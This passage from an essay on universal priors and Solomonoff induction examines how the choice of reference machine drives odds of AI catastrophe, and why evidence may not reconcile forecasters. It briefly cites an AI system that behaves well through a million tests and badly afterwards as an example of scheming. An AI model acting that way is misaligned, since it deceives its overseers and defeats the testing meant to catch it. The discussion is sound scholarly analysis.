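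A defender can answer that the theorem is about the whole family. Changing the coin while keeping the machine fixed usually changes the prior. Someone with independent reasons for choosing one machine and a fair coin can still say that short programs get more weight. But universality can't be one of those reasons, because every member of the family is universal.

Different weights on the same hypotheses can also produce the same prior. Suppose that hypothesis A predicts that governments will sign a certain treaty, B predicts that they won't, and under C a fair coin toss decides whether events follow A or B. Weights of 1/3 each make the treaty 50 per cent likely, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Because C is an equal mixture of A and B, the two sets of weights will also give the same predictions after any later evidence, so a forecaster's predictions can't reveal which set they used.

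Sterkenburg proves that this happens generally. Hutter had argued for weights of 2^-K because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior can be written with weights that have this property, and calls the supposed optimality "meaningless".

Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares two natural ways to weight a hypothesis, 2^-K and the probability that random bits begin with a code for the hypothesis. Changing the machine can change the second weight by more than any constant factor. The K-based weights are stable up to a constant factor, but Lang considers them "ultimately arbitrary" because many other weightings would give nearly the same overall predictions.

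Once someone has fixed the prior, the treaty has a definite probability, so the predictions themselves are not vague. But the choice of prior is a problem for forecasters who quote odds between theories as though simplicity had determined them.

Averaging over universal machines replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a predictor that gives some weight to every universal machine and averages their priors. The result is another universal prior, and every universal prior can be produced this way. A forecaster who gives half the weight to a machine that makes catastrophe nearly certain, by giving it a very short program, will therefore start with a probability of catastrophe near one half or higher.

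### A late switch

Neth's "gruesome" machine, described earlier, was a version of Python that inverted its output after ten bits, but the switch can come much later. On an ordinary machine, a program that prints a million zeros and then ones for ever needs about 20 bits to specify the number one million, plus some instructions. If this makes it 30 bits longer than a program that prints only zeros, the prior odds favour endless zeros by about a billion to one. On a machine that inverts its output after the millionth bit, the odds are reversed. Observing a million zeros would not change the odds for a forecaster using either machine, because both hypotheses predict them with certainty.

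Neth describes the machine in words, and the mixing lemma gives an explicit prior of this kind. Let ρ predict exactly a million zeros followed by ones, and give it a weight of 0.999. After a million zeros, its weight is still at least 0.999, because ρ gave those zeros a probability of 1, the highest possible. The forecaster then assigns a probability of at least 99.9 per cent to the next bit being a 1. If another zero appears, ρ is refuted and the forecaster's predictions come from the rest of the prior. But a different universal prior would have placed the switch one step later, and for a run of zeros of any length, some universal prior makes it very likely that the next bit is a 1.

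Neth connects this to Goodman's puzzle about "green". An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. An AI system that behaves well in a million tests and badly afterwards would fit the same pattern, although simplicity arguments for scheming also rely on how training works.

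### Whether the machines are contrived

Defenders of the universal prior reply that nobody would choose such machines except to prove a point. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic and indifference machines unnatural, and hope their negative results will help guide a search for natural ones. The length of the program needed to translate between machines gives a rough measure of how contrived a machine is. In the table below, the lengths for the dogmatic and indifference machines come from Leike and Hutter, and the others follow from the definitions. The middle column leaves out the length of U's own description, and all entries ignore small constants.

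| Machine | Bits needed to run it on U | Bits needed to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to c | K(c) + K(k) | k |
| Dogmatic, with policy π and threshold ε | K(π) + K(ε) | -log2 ε |
| Indifferent for m steps | K(m) | m |
| Gruesome, with a switch after n bits | K(n) | K(n) |

The reply is strongest when the favoured item is long. A machine with a shortcut to a 100,000-bit history needs a definition at least that long, so anyone who compared it with an ordinary programming language would notice that somebody had written the history into it.

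The objection that such machines are contrived is weaker when the favoured item is short. "Do nothing" is a simple policy, so a machine dogmatically committed to it may need only a few dozen bits beyond U. With ε = 0.01, translating back takes about seven bits. Specifying a switch after a million bits also takes few bits, and the translation is about the same length in both directions, so neither the ordinary nor the gruesome machine looks more contrived when described in terms of the other. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which would allow both the "do nothing" machine and the gruesome one.

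A stricter tolerance would exclude more machines, but it has to be measured from some starting machine, and Leike and Hutter observe that we would still have to choose that one. Researchers have tried to find a better standard by defining a natural machine. Without such a standard, calling a language "contrived" is a judgement that may be sensible but does not follow from the mathematics of universal priors.

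The results prove that for any computable hypothesis and any probability below 1, some universal prior assigns the hypothesis at least that probability. They do not show that such priors are common, that the languages people actually use disagree this much, or that every reasonable person's prior is arbitrary. Someone may have adopted a language because it worked well in physics or programming, long before anyone used it to compare AI futures. That would be a reason to trust it more than a language designed to favour a particular answer, even though both define universal priors.

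The results also leave the guarantees about prediction intact. As Young points out, a universal prior can lead to terrible decisions without contradicting its error bounds, because those bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. However, a prior's being universal doesn't make its odds objective. Two forecasters can both hold universal priors and update correctly, yet disagree by a factor of a million about the odds that AI ends in catastrophe. Showing that one of them is more reasonable requires defending a choice of machine.

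## Attempts to single out a fair reference machine

Most people would accept an ordinary programming language as a fair reference machine, but would consider it cheating to use a machine with a detailed history of the coming century built in. Several researchers have tried to turn that intuition into a rule that selects one machine, or at least one way of weighting all machines.

### Natural and small machines

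Rathmanner and Hutter call a universal machine natural if it doesn't make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple. Their example of a fairly unbiased language is assembly, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. Suppose a programmer designs a language in which the variable j already holds a long random string c. In that language, "print j" is a complete description of c. But once compiled into assembly, the program has to contain c in full, so it is no longer short.

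This test works only if the processor is fair. An engineer could store c in the hardware, which would make the assembly code short too. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that such hardware is clearly not a natural design, but they admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. They propose that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. There is no agreed reference machine, and they concede that looking for the most natural candidate is circular. They expect the exact choice to matter little in practice, but description lengths may differ between even reasonable machines by enough bits to reverse the odds.

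They also observe that K depends only on what a machine outputs for each input, so choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a code that gives every Turing machine a name. People may find it easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine, but they could still disagree about the code, since someone could give a very short name to the Turing machine that prints c.

Choosing the smallest universal machine still leaves room for taste, because size can be measured in different ways. One person may count a Turing machine's rules, another the logic gates in a processor, and a third the bits in a language's interpreter written in that same language. Each count is a description length in some language for building machines, and different counts can favour different machines. If the standard parts for building processors included a chip that stored c, a machine biased towards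 c could be very small.

Agreeing on the parts would not always single out one machine either. If the count treats 0 and 1 alike, swapping the 0s and 1s throughout the rules of the smallest universal Turing machine produces another machine of the same size. The new machine gives each string the length that the old one gives to the same string with every bit flipped. If a forecaster writes 1 for each disaster that happens and 0 for each that doesn't, the two machines swap the lengths of the future with no disasters and the future with all of them. The difference between those lengths may be only a few bits, because a short program can flip bits, but size provides no reason to prefer either machine.

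### Letting machines rank one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to derive the ranking from the machines themselves. He compared an ordinary universal computer, U_nice, with U_bad, which outputs a string s of a million coin tosses when given a one-bit program.

U_bad can emulate U_nice after reading one extra bit, but U_nice needs about a million extra bits to emulate U_bad, because those bits have to supply s. Müller's idea was that unnatural computers are hard to emulate, and that this might give them low weight without anyone having to judge them unnatural.

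Müller turns the idea into a random walk. After a universal computer reads one bit, the way it will treat the rest of its input defines another computer, and the walk moves there. A coin toss chooses the bit if both values lead to universal computers; otherwise the walk follows the one that does. The hope is that the walk eventually spends a fixed share of its time at each computer, wherever it started. Müller would use these shares, called a stationary distribution, as weights and define the probability of a string as the weighted average of its probabilities on all universal computers.

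With two computers the method works well. Suppose the walk moves from U_nice to U_bad with a probability of 1/1,000 at each step, and from U_bad to U_nice with a probability of 1/2. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the walk spends 500 times as long at U_nice as at U_bad, and U_nice gets 99.8 per cent of the weight.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs a sequence of computers M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which Mi reads i bits. If they are all 0, Mi becomes an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it becomes the next computer in the sequence. Every member is universal, because reading enough zeros turns it into an ordinary universal computer. The probability of moving to the next computer is 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2, 7/8 at M3, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk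 that starts at M1 has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning. As the walk continues, the probability of finding it at any particular computer falls to zero, so there are no long-run shares to use as weights. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

The method can work if the set of computers is restricted. Müller picks a string u of at least two bits and a favourite universal computer, then alters the other computers so that they reset to the favourite whenever u appears in the input. The walk then keeps returning to the favourite, and a stationary distribution exists. If u has two bits, the favourite gets at least a quarter of the weight. Someone still has to choose u and the favourite, and Müller acknowledges that different choices would give different probabilities.

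Even where the weights exist, they may not penalise contrived computers much. Müller proves that if one computer can emulate another by reading k extra bits, its weight is at most 2^k times the other's. U_bad needs one extra bit to emulate U_nice, so in a set containing both, the bound allows U_bad up to twice the weight of U_nice.

His more general argument concerns renaming. Suppose one string stands for catastrophe and another for continued control, and we swap the two wherever any computer outputs them. The computers can still emulate one another as before, because the swap does not affect how they read their input. If the original set had stationary weights, the renamed set has equally good ones, but the probabilities of the two futures are swapped. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. His theorems cover only random walks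 of this kind, but the argument is convincing for any method that relies only on how machines relate to one another, since those relations do not depend on what the strings stand for. A method that used facts about the world might avoid the problem, but someone would have to choose the facts. Five years after Müller's attempt, Leike and Hutter wrote that "no answer is in sight".

### Averaging over machines

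A forecaster could also choose the weights directly. Young calls a distribution over universal machines a hyperprior. If H(U) is the weight of machine U, the averaged prior is

P(x) = the sum of H(U) × P_U(x) over all universal machines U.

As mentioned earlier, these averages form exactly the same class as the universal priors themselves. The less obvious half of Young's proof shows that an average can reproduce any chosen universal prior ξ. Let c be some average in which every universal prior has positive weight. A program can approximate c, so c is itself one of the hypotheses to which ξ gives weight. Suppose that weight is 0.02. Remove half of it and rescale what is left:

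ξ' = (ξ - 0.01c) / 0.99.

The new prior ξ' still gives every hypothesis some weight, so it is universal. Rearranging the equation gives ξ = 0.99ξ' + 0.01c, so ξ is an average over all universal priors, with at least 99 per cent of the weight on ξ'. A forecaster can therefore include every machine and still get exactly the prior they wanted.

Putting a further distribution over hyperpriors doesn't help, because an average of averages is still an average over universal priors. Young accepts that the predictor depends on its hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on its machine. His one modest lesson for the search for natural machines is that any special class of them must exclude some weightings, since arbitrary weights lead back to the full class.

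Averaging over machines does make the odds less extreme. In the earlier example, each forecaster's machine gives that forecaster's favoured future a 200-bit advantage, or odds of about 10^60 to 1. If we give the first machine a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25, the averaged prior favours catastrophe by 3 to 1. The program lengths have cancelled out, so this ratio comes entirely from the weights, which measure how much we trust each forecaster's concepts. Equal weights would not be neutral either, because somebody could list nine slight variants of the first machine and only one version of the second.

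Young designed the hyperprior to learn from many separate sequences, such as the documents in a training set. The usual regret bound then covers the whole collection, so a forecaster with enough comparable cases could learn which machine to trust. It is unclear what cases would be comparable for a technology without precedent.

### Giving the machine everything already known

People always forecast with some background knowledge, and a predictor that starts with the same knowledge may depend less on its choice of reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to supply it. The machine can receive the knowledge as an extra input, so that a hypothesis's length counts only the bits needed to describe it given that knowledge. Or the knowledge can be placed at the start of the sequence, as though the predictor had already observed it. They suggest that if the sequence began with all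 scientific knowledge, the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions. But the machines with a late switch show that no record is long enough to guarantee this.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) develops the extra-input approach much further. It starts with a puzzle in arithmetic modulo 19, where the only numbers are 0 to 18 and counting past 18 returns to 0. An unknown function f maps each of these numbers to one of them. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0).

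About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers has an equal share of them. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x - 4)(x - 8)(x - 11)

fits just as well, because the product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives f(0) = 9. Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small family of functions to avoid fitting accidents in the data. The straight lines form a family of 361 functions, but so do the functions x³ - 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival. Past experience can't settle the matter by itself, since a list of solved problems is one more set of observations, and the same counting argument applies to the next problem on the list.

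Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring accessible hypotheses. For example, a simple learning program can settle on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. Nobody could have singled out the rival formula that early, because it contains all three observed inputs. There are 969 ways to choose three inputs out of 19, so naming the right three in advance takes about ten bits, which alone puts the rival at a disadvantage of roughly 1,000 to 1.

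How accessible information is depends on what someone already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, and a person who has memorised the play needs only the title. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a predictor has available its information vantage point. They model it as a universal machine U with a second input tape, the oracle, which holds a library q of background information. A program can look things up in q, so it needs only an address for anything stored there. The library can include interpreters for every known programming language. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that U outputs x when it runs a random program with access to q.

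Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. Then

loss of M^q on x - loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x) + a constant,

where both losses are log losses. I(p : x) is the information that the rival's code holds about the data beyond what is in q. It equals the number of bits x costs given q, minus the number it costs given both q and p. If the data cost 500 bits with the library alone and 440 with the rival's code as well, the rival can win by at most 60 bits plus the constant.

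The bound holds because U can run the rival if it has the rival's code, so the description length of x given both q and p is at most the rival's loss plus a constant. Subtracting that length from the loss of M^q gives the bound. Earlier versions used the length of the rival's program, which can be misleading because a program may contain a huge file of random numbers unrelated to the data. The new bound doesn't count them. But a program that contains next year's sports results may easily beat M^q at predicting sports.

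A second theorem limits how much of this information anyone can expect to produce. If a short program writes the rival's code using only q and random bits, the expected information about x in that code is at most the program's length plus a constant, and the chance of exceeding that limit by k bits is at most 2^-k. Someone may beat M^q by luck, but no accessible method can be expected to beat it by much. This conclusion assumes that people who design predictors are physical processes that a computer could simulate. M^q is also an ideal that no computer can calculate exactly.

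### Two forecasters with the same library

If two forecasters used exactly the same U and q, they would have the same prior and nothing to argue about. Having read the same books and papers is a weaker condition, but it removes much of the difference between them.

The 200-bit advantages in the earlier example came from the extra length needed to explain unfamiliar concepts. A shared library contains both explanations, so each future's description needs only an address in place of the explanation. If the library holds a million passages and all addresses have the same length, each address takes about 20 bits. Neither future is then simpler on either machine, and the extreme odds in opposite directions disappear.

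But addresses can differ in length. Suppose the first forecaster's index gives the explanation of scheming a four-bit address and the explanation of institutional control a 14-bit one, and the second forecaster's index does the opposite. The first forecaster starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 for catastrophe, and the second with 1,024 to 1 against it. Their odds differ by a factor of about a million, even though they own the same texts. Ebtekar and colleagues recognise that not every item can have the shortest address. They illustrate the importance of arrangement with Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a book there are generally as long as the book itself, unless the librarians have put it somewhere prominent.

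The constant in the theorem also depends on U. Ebtekar and colleagues say that a suitable choice of U makes the constants in their proofs small, but they give no figure. They hope that everyone could agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it, and suggest that physics might help to identify it. They also point out that any finite library can be built into another universal machine, on which the ordinary universal prior gives the same predictions. A vantage point is therefore a reference machine with somebody's knowledge built in. If a forecaster's library contains a detailed account of one future, that future has a shorter description on the forecaster's machine, whether the account came from careful research or from a novel.

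Forecasters who agree on U and q must also decide whether to put the historical record in the library or treat it as part of the sequence to be predicted. Rathmanner and Hutter considered these two ways of supplying background knowledge nearly equivalent, but Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, show that the results can differ sharply. For example, suppose the record is a million zeros and the forecaster wants the probability that the next bit is 1. If the zeros are part of the sequence, a program on an ordinary machine needs about 20 bits to specify when the switch happens, so the odds against a 1 are roughly a million to one. If the zeros are in the library, a program can just output 1, and the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum however long the record is.

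The same thing happens in the modular puzzle. Once the three observations are in the library, a short program can build the rival function from them without using ten bits to name the inputs. For AI, a sudden break with past trends takes many bits to describe if the forecaster treats history as data to be predicted, but few if the forecaster stores the history in the library, because the end of the record already marks the moment of the break. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend the first approach for keeping total loss low over a long series of predictions, and the second for limiting the loss on each new episode separately. A unique transition to advanced AI could reasonably count as either the next step in a long series or a new episode.

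None of this makes accessibility a sign of truth, nor do Ebtekar and colleagues claim it does. They write that a vantage point can constrain only the rival predictors we could actually use, not the environment. Their example is the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which would have appeared inaccessible to someone in 1960, though people later built it. A forecaster at that time who treated inaccessible futures as unlikely would have given little weight to what happened. Concepts often enter a library because they have described the world well, which may be some reason to trust short addresses. But concepts also enter because they make good stories, and the length of an address doesn't show why a concept entered.

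The guarantee also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. For any forecaster that must answer yes or no, there is a sequence of outcomes on which every answer is wrong, even though either always answering yes or always answering no would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural because constructing one requires calculations that no computer can complete. They leave a bound for other kinds of loss to future work.

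### Arguments for a machine as assumptions about the world

Sterkenburg raises an objection that applies to every attempt to single out a machine. Universality supports all universal priors equally, so anyone who prefers one machine needs another argument. Sterkenburg thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about which patterns the world is likely to contain. He would rather researchers state those assumptions and ask where they hold.

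Ebtekar and colleagues, writing six months later, accept much of this. They cite Sterkenburg and ask researchers who explain the success of machine learning by the low complexity of real data, "low complexity relative to what, and why". Their answer to "relative to what" is the information vantage point. Their answer to "why" is that we have to favour accessible methods because we cannot use any others, and that no accessible method can be expected to do much better than M^q. They agree that this is an inductive bias, but they justify it by the limits on predictors, without assuming that the world is simple.

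That is a good reason to give a predictor all the available information. It doesn't help us choose between the forecasters with opposite indexes, because their log losses differ by at most about ten bits, the kind of constant the theorem allows. To defend one index, a forecaster would have to argue, for example, that theories of institutions have predicted the course of earlier technologies better than theories of deceptive agents have. Such an argument might well succeed, but it would rest on the theories' historical record, which opponents could dispute without mentioning program length.

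## Whether evidence removes the dependence on the machine

The choice of reference machine would matter less if evidence eventually overrode it. Defenders of the universal prior can point to theorems showing that forecasters who start from different universal priors almost surely come to agree, and that a poor starting prior can add only a limited total amount of prediction error. Both theorems are correct, but they describe long series of observations, and we may observe the outcome of advanced AI only once.

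### Agreement in the long run

Suppose two people forecast rain every day. One starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 that it rains on 40 per cent of days rather than 80 per cent, and the other starts with the same odds in favour of 80 per cent. If 80 per cent is correct, each day's weather provides about half a bit of evidence for it on average. The person who started out wrong needs 20 bits to become as confident in 80 per cent as the other was at the start, which takes about six weeks.

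David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result in 1962. Suppose a forecaster gives positive probability only to events that a rival also considers possible, and both update by Bayes' rule on the same growing record. The forecaster can then be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events, shrinks towards zero.

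Universal priors meet this condition in both directions. As Neth explains, one universal prior always gives a sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that another gives it, so if one gives an event positive probability, the other does too. Merging also covers distant events, so with enough data the two forecasters would agree even about a catastrophe centuries away.

The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. The machines with a late switch show that, for a record of any length, some pair of universal priors still assigns very different probabilities to the next bit. Sterkenburg also notes that every pair of universal predictors has sequences on which their predictions never converge, although these sequences have a combined probability of zero.

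### What a bound on regret allows in a single case

Under the regret bound, if a hypothesis has a prior weight of about one in a million, a universal predictor's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 20 bits.

Over a million daily forecasts, 20 bits averages only 0.00002 bits per forecast. If a rival assigns 100 per cent to the right answer every day, the predictor can assign it 50 per cent on at most 20 of those days, since each such forecast uses up one of the 20 bits.

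The predictor may use up all 20 bits on a single question. It can give a probability of 2^-20, about one in a million, to an outcome to which its rival gives probability 1. If that outcome occurs, the predictor is disastrously wrong but still within its bound. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to trust its first answer to an important question. Neth makes the same point about merging, which leaves short-run disagreements unaffected.

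A question that arises only once can have plenty of evidence bearing on it. A patient may have only one heart operation, but the surgeon has records of thousands of others. Whether the choice of machine matters for such a question depends on how well the evidence separates the rival hypotheses.

### Neth's dilemma

Another difficulty for the merging theorem is that no one can calculate a universal prior exactly. Defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to merging.

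The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prediction method, the construction builds an infinite sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never predicts it better than a coin toss and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

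For a method that always gives a probability of 50 per cent, the construction produces endless zeros. A second computable method might give endless zeros a probability of 50 per cent from the start. If the data are endless zeros, the second method's probability that they will continue for ever approaches one, while the first method's stays at zero. Their disagreement about this event therefore approaches the maximum on the same evidence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

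Exact universal priors merge as evidence accumulates, but nobody can compute them, and computable approximations may never merge. Defenders of the universal prior could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this would build in assumptions about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A defender might also treat the exact prior as their real belief and the approximation as a tool for reporting it, but Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold an uncomputable belief.

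The dilemma shows that universality can't guarantee agreement between forecasters who use real methods, but not that they are likely to polarise. If two forecasters each give the other's whole method even a one-in-a-million weight, neither rules out anything the other allows, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies again. Many people in a serious debate could give each other's methods that much weight, though they would still have to wait for evidence that distinguishes their views.

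### When the record fits both views

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that such evidence may not arrive in time. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even though no human has seen such an impact, because telescopes can measure the asteroid's path, and those measurements lead people with different starting opinions to the same narrow estimate.

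The essay treats AI catastrophe differently. Its two idealised forecasters, a pessimist and an optimist, have models that fit the history of AI equally well, so another year without disaster barely changes their odds (evidential screening). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and suggests ways to express the uncertainty without reducing it to a single probability.

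One might expect the disagreement to shrink when each forecaster averages over many models. The essay answers with a lower bound. Divide the models into a high-risk cluster, which gives catastrophe a probability of a, and a low-risk cluster, which gives it b. Suppose that the pessimist's framework favours the high-risk cluster by D bits, the optimist's favours the low-risk cluster by D bits, and the evidence shifts the odds by at most s bits. If no other models matter, then

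pessimist's total - optimist's total ≥ (a - b) × (1 - 2/(1 + 2^(D-s))).

When D is much larger than s, the last fraction is close to zero and the two totals differ by almost a - b. Averaging hardly helps, because each forecaster's average consists almost entirely of one cluster.

With a = 0.9, b = 0.05 and D = 10, the pessimist starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 for the high-risk models and a total probability of catastrophe of about 0.90. The optimist starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 and a total of about 0.05. The table shows what happens as both receive independent pieces of evidence, each eight times as probable under the low-risk models as under the high-risk ones.

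| Pieces of evidence | Pessimist's odds, high-risk to low-risk | Pessimist's total | Optimist's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.899 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 128 to 1 | 0.893 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 0.220 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 1 to 256 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 1 to 2,048 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One piece of evidence barely changes either total. The evidence must favour the low-risk models by 2^20, or about a million to one, to bring the pessimist's total down to the optimist's starting total. Seven pieces are more than enough if they are independent. Most of the fall in the pessimist's total comes between the second and fifth pieces, so a forecaster whose total has barely changed after two may be close to changing their mind.

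### What the proof assumes

The ten bits in the example are an assumption. Nobody has measured how strongly any real forecaster's framework favours one cluster, and the essay says only that "perhaps" the two frameworks differ in this way. Stated probabilities don't reveal the figure either. If each framework favoured its own cluster by five bits, the totals would be 0.87 and 0.08, similar to the totals for ten bits. But evidence of about 1,000 to 1 would then be enough to move the pessimist to the optimist's starting point, whereas ten bits would require about a million to 1.

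The bound also assumes that models of intermediate risk have little weight. If both forecasters gave half their weight to models that put the risk at 0.3, their overall risk estimates would be about 0.60 and 0.18. Such models can therefore halve the disagreement, provided their descriptions are about equally short in both frameworks.

Screening is another assumption. The theorem assumes that the evidence shifts the odds by only a few bits, and doesn't show that this is true of AI. Yet the essay states that the property "proves" that data cannot wash out the priors for unprecedented risks, even after a thousand years of safe AI.

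The claim about a thousand years holds only for some models. Suppose the probability of catastrophe within a century is 0.9 under the high-risk models and 0.05 under the low-risk ones. If the century passes safely, that outcome favours the low-risk models by 9.5 to 1, because its probability was 0.95 under them and 0.1 under the high-risk models. Survival is uninformative only where the models give the same probability of surviving the period so far, for example because in both the danger begins once AI passes a threshold it hasn't yet reached.

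Some writers would object that survival can't count as evidence, since nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the related claim that this selection effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record.

The proof has a gap. It combines all the models in each cluster into one average model and assumes that both forecasters share these two averages. But the averages depend on how much weight each model gets, and the weights depend on the machine. One can repair the proof by requiring that every high-risk model gives catastrophe a probability of at least 0.9 and every low-risk model at most 0.05. Then, if the evidence shifts neither forecaster's odds, the pessimist's total probability of catastrophe is at least 0.899 and the optimist's is at most 0.051, however they divide the weight within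 each cluster. The forecasters still disagree, but screening must now hold separately for each forecaster's averages.

### Evidence that moves rivals in opposite directions

The gap in the proof also affects the essay's next argument, that new evidence may make the forecasters disagree more. Its example is an AI model that finds many "zero-day exploits", ways to attack software through flaws the software's makers don't know about. The pessimist concludes that capabilities are outpacing control and raises their estimate of the risk. The optimist expects the warning to lead to regulation and lowers theirs. The essay calls this differential screening.

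Evidence can't bring the forecasters' odds closer together if they share the same two average models, as the proof supposes. Both forecasters would then multiply their odds by the same number, the ratio of the exploits' probabilities under the high-risk and low-risk averages. Their odds would therefore always differ by a factor of about a million. They differ by that factor in every row of the table, including the last, where the two totals are almost identical.

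Opposite updates are possible if the forecasters divide the weight within each cluster differently. Consider four models.

| Model | Risk | Probability of many exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun control | High | 0.8 |
| People gradually hand power to unremarkable systems | High | 0.2 |
| Early warnings lead to effective regulation | Low | 0.8 |
| Capabilities stall | Low | 0.2 |

The pessimist and the optimist both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the same exploits move them in opposite directions. The pessimist almost always imagines catastrophe as the result of capabilities outrunning control, and safety as the result of capabilities stalling, so the exploits favour high risk by 4 to 1. The optimist associates catastrophe with a gradual handover and safety with regulation, so the exploits favour low risk by 4 to 1.

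The essay models the difference in log odds as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap by a limited amount. Suppose the gap is 20 bits and each step is one bit. If 40 per cent of observations widen the gap, closing it takes 100 observations on average, and if 49 per cent do, it takes 1,000. If 60 per cent widen it, the chance that it ever closes is about 1 in 3,300. The expected wait is 20/(1 - 2q), where q is the share of observations that widen the gap. As q approaches one half, the wait grows without limit, but far more slowly than an exponential would, so the essay overstates the growth when it calls it superexponential.

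Nobody has estimated q for real forecasters, and it may change over time. In the example, the pessimist and the optimist agree on how probable the exploits were under each of the four models. They could then watch whether governments respond with effective rules, which the regulation model predicts and the model in which capabilities outrun control does not. An observation that divides people over whether risk is high or low may still help them test the more detailed models behind their views.

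### Whether everyday knowledge already discriminates

A commenter on the essay rejected its claim about evidence, giving the example of intelligent aliens who see a meteor the size of the Moon heading towards their planet, which no meteor has ever struck. The aliens could use physics and geology to predict their extinction without any previous case. The commenter argued that the ordinary world likewise contains more than enough information about algorithms, economics and geopolitics to settle the question of AI. People debating AI risk argue about how these things work, and other facts bear on each point. In the commenter's view, a sufficiently patient reasoner could follow all these arguments to the end, or even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence.

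The essayist answered that the aliens already know the mechanism, because gravity and collisions operate elsewhere, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. Even a lot of data can't distinguish between two models that predict it equally well. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because anyone running a simulation has to know which laws to simulate, and an ideal Bayesian knows only which candidate laws fit the data.

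The essayist is right that one can always construct such a pair of models by making two copies of the best available account of everything observed so far, then adding catastrophe to one and safety to the other. But that doesn't show that people in the debate hold such models. A forecaster who expects institutions to control AI usually reasons from how institutions handled earlier technologies, and those reasons can turn out to be wrong. The commenter's case is strongest for reasons of this kind and weakest for a final step without precedent, such as how a system far more capable than people would behave.

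### What forecasting records show

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in which subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed greatly about risks to humanity. In April and May 2023 it followed up with an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 is 20 per cent among the concerned participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

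The journalist Dylan Matthews noted that if missing information had been the problem, so much exposure to new information and opposing views would have changed people's minds more. This fits the essay's account, but people may instead have distrusted unfamiliar arguments or been reluctant to abandon a public position. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

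When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms from AI, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights the sceptics' concern about this longer period. If the sceptics' framework made every AI disaster very hard to describe, they should have given a low figure here too. The two groups seem to disagree partly about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be, and evidence about the pace of AI can bear on the timing.

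That evidence has since accumulated quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

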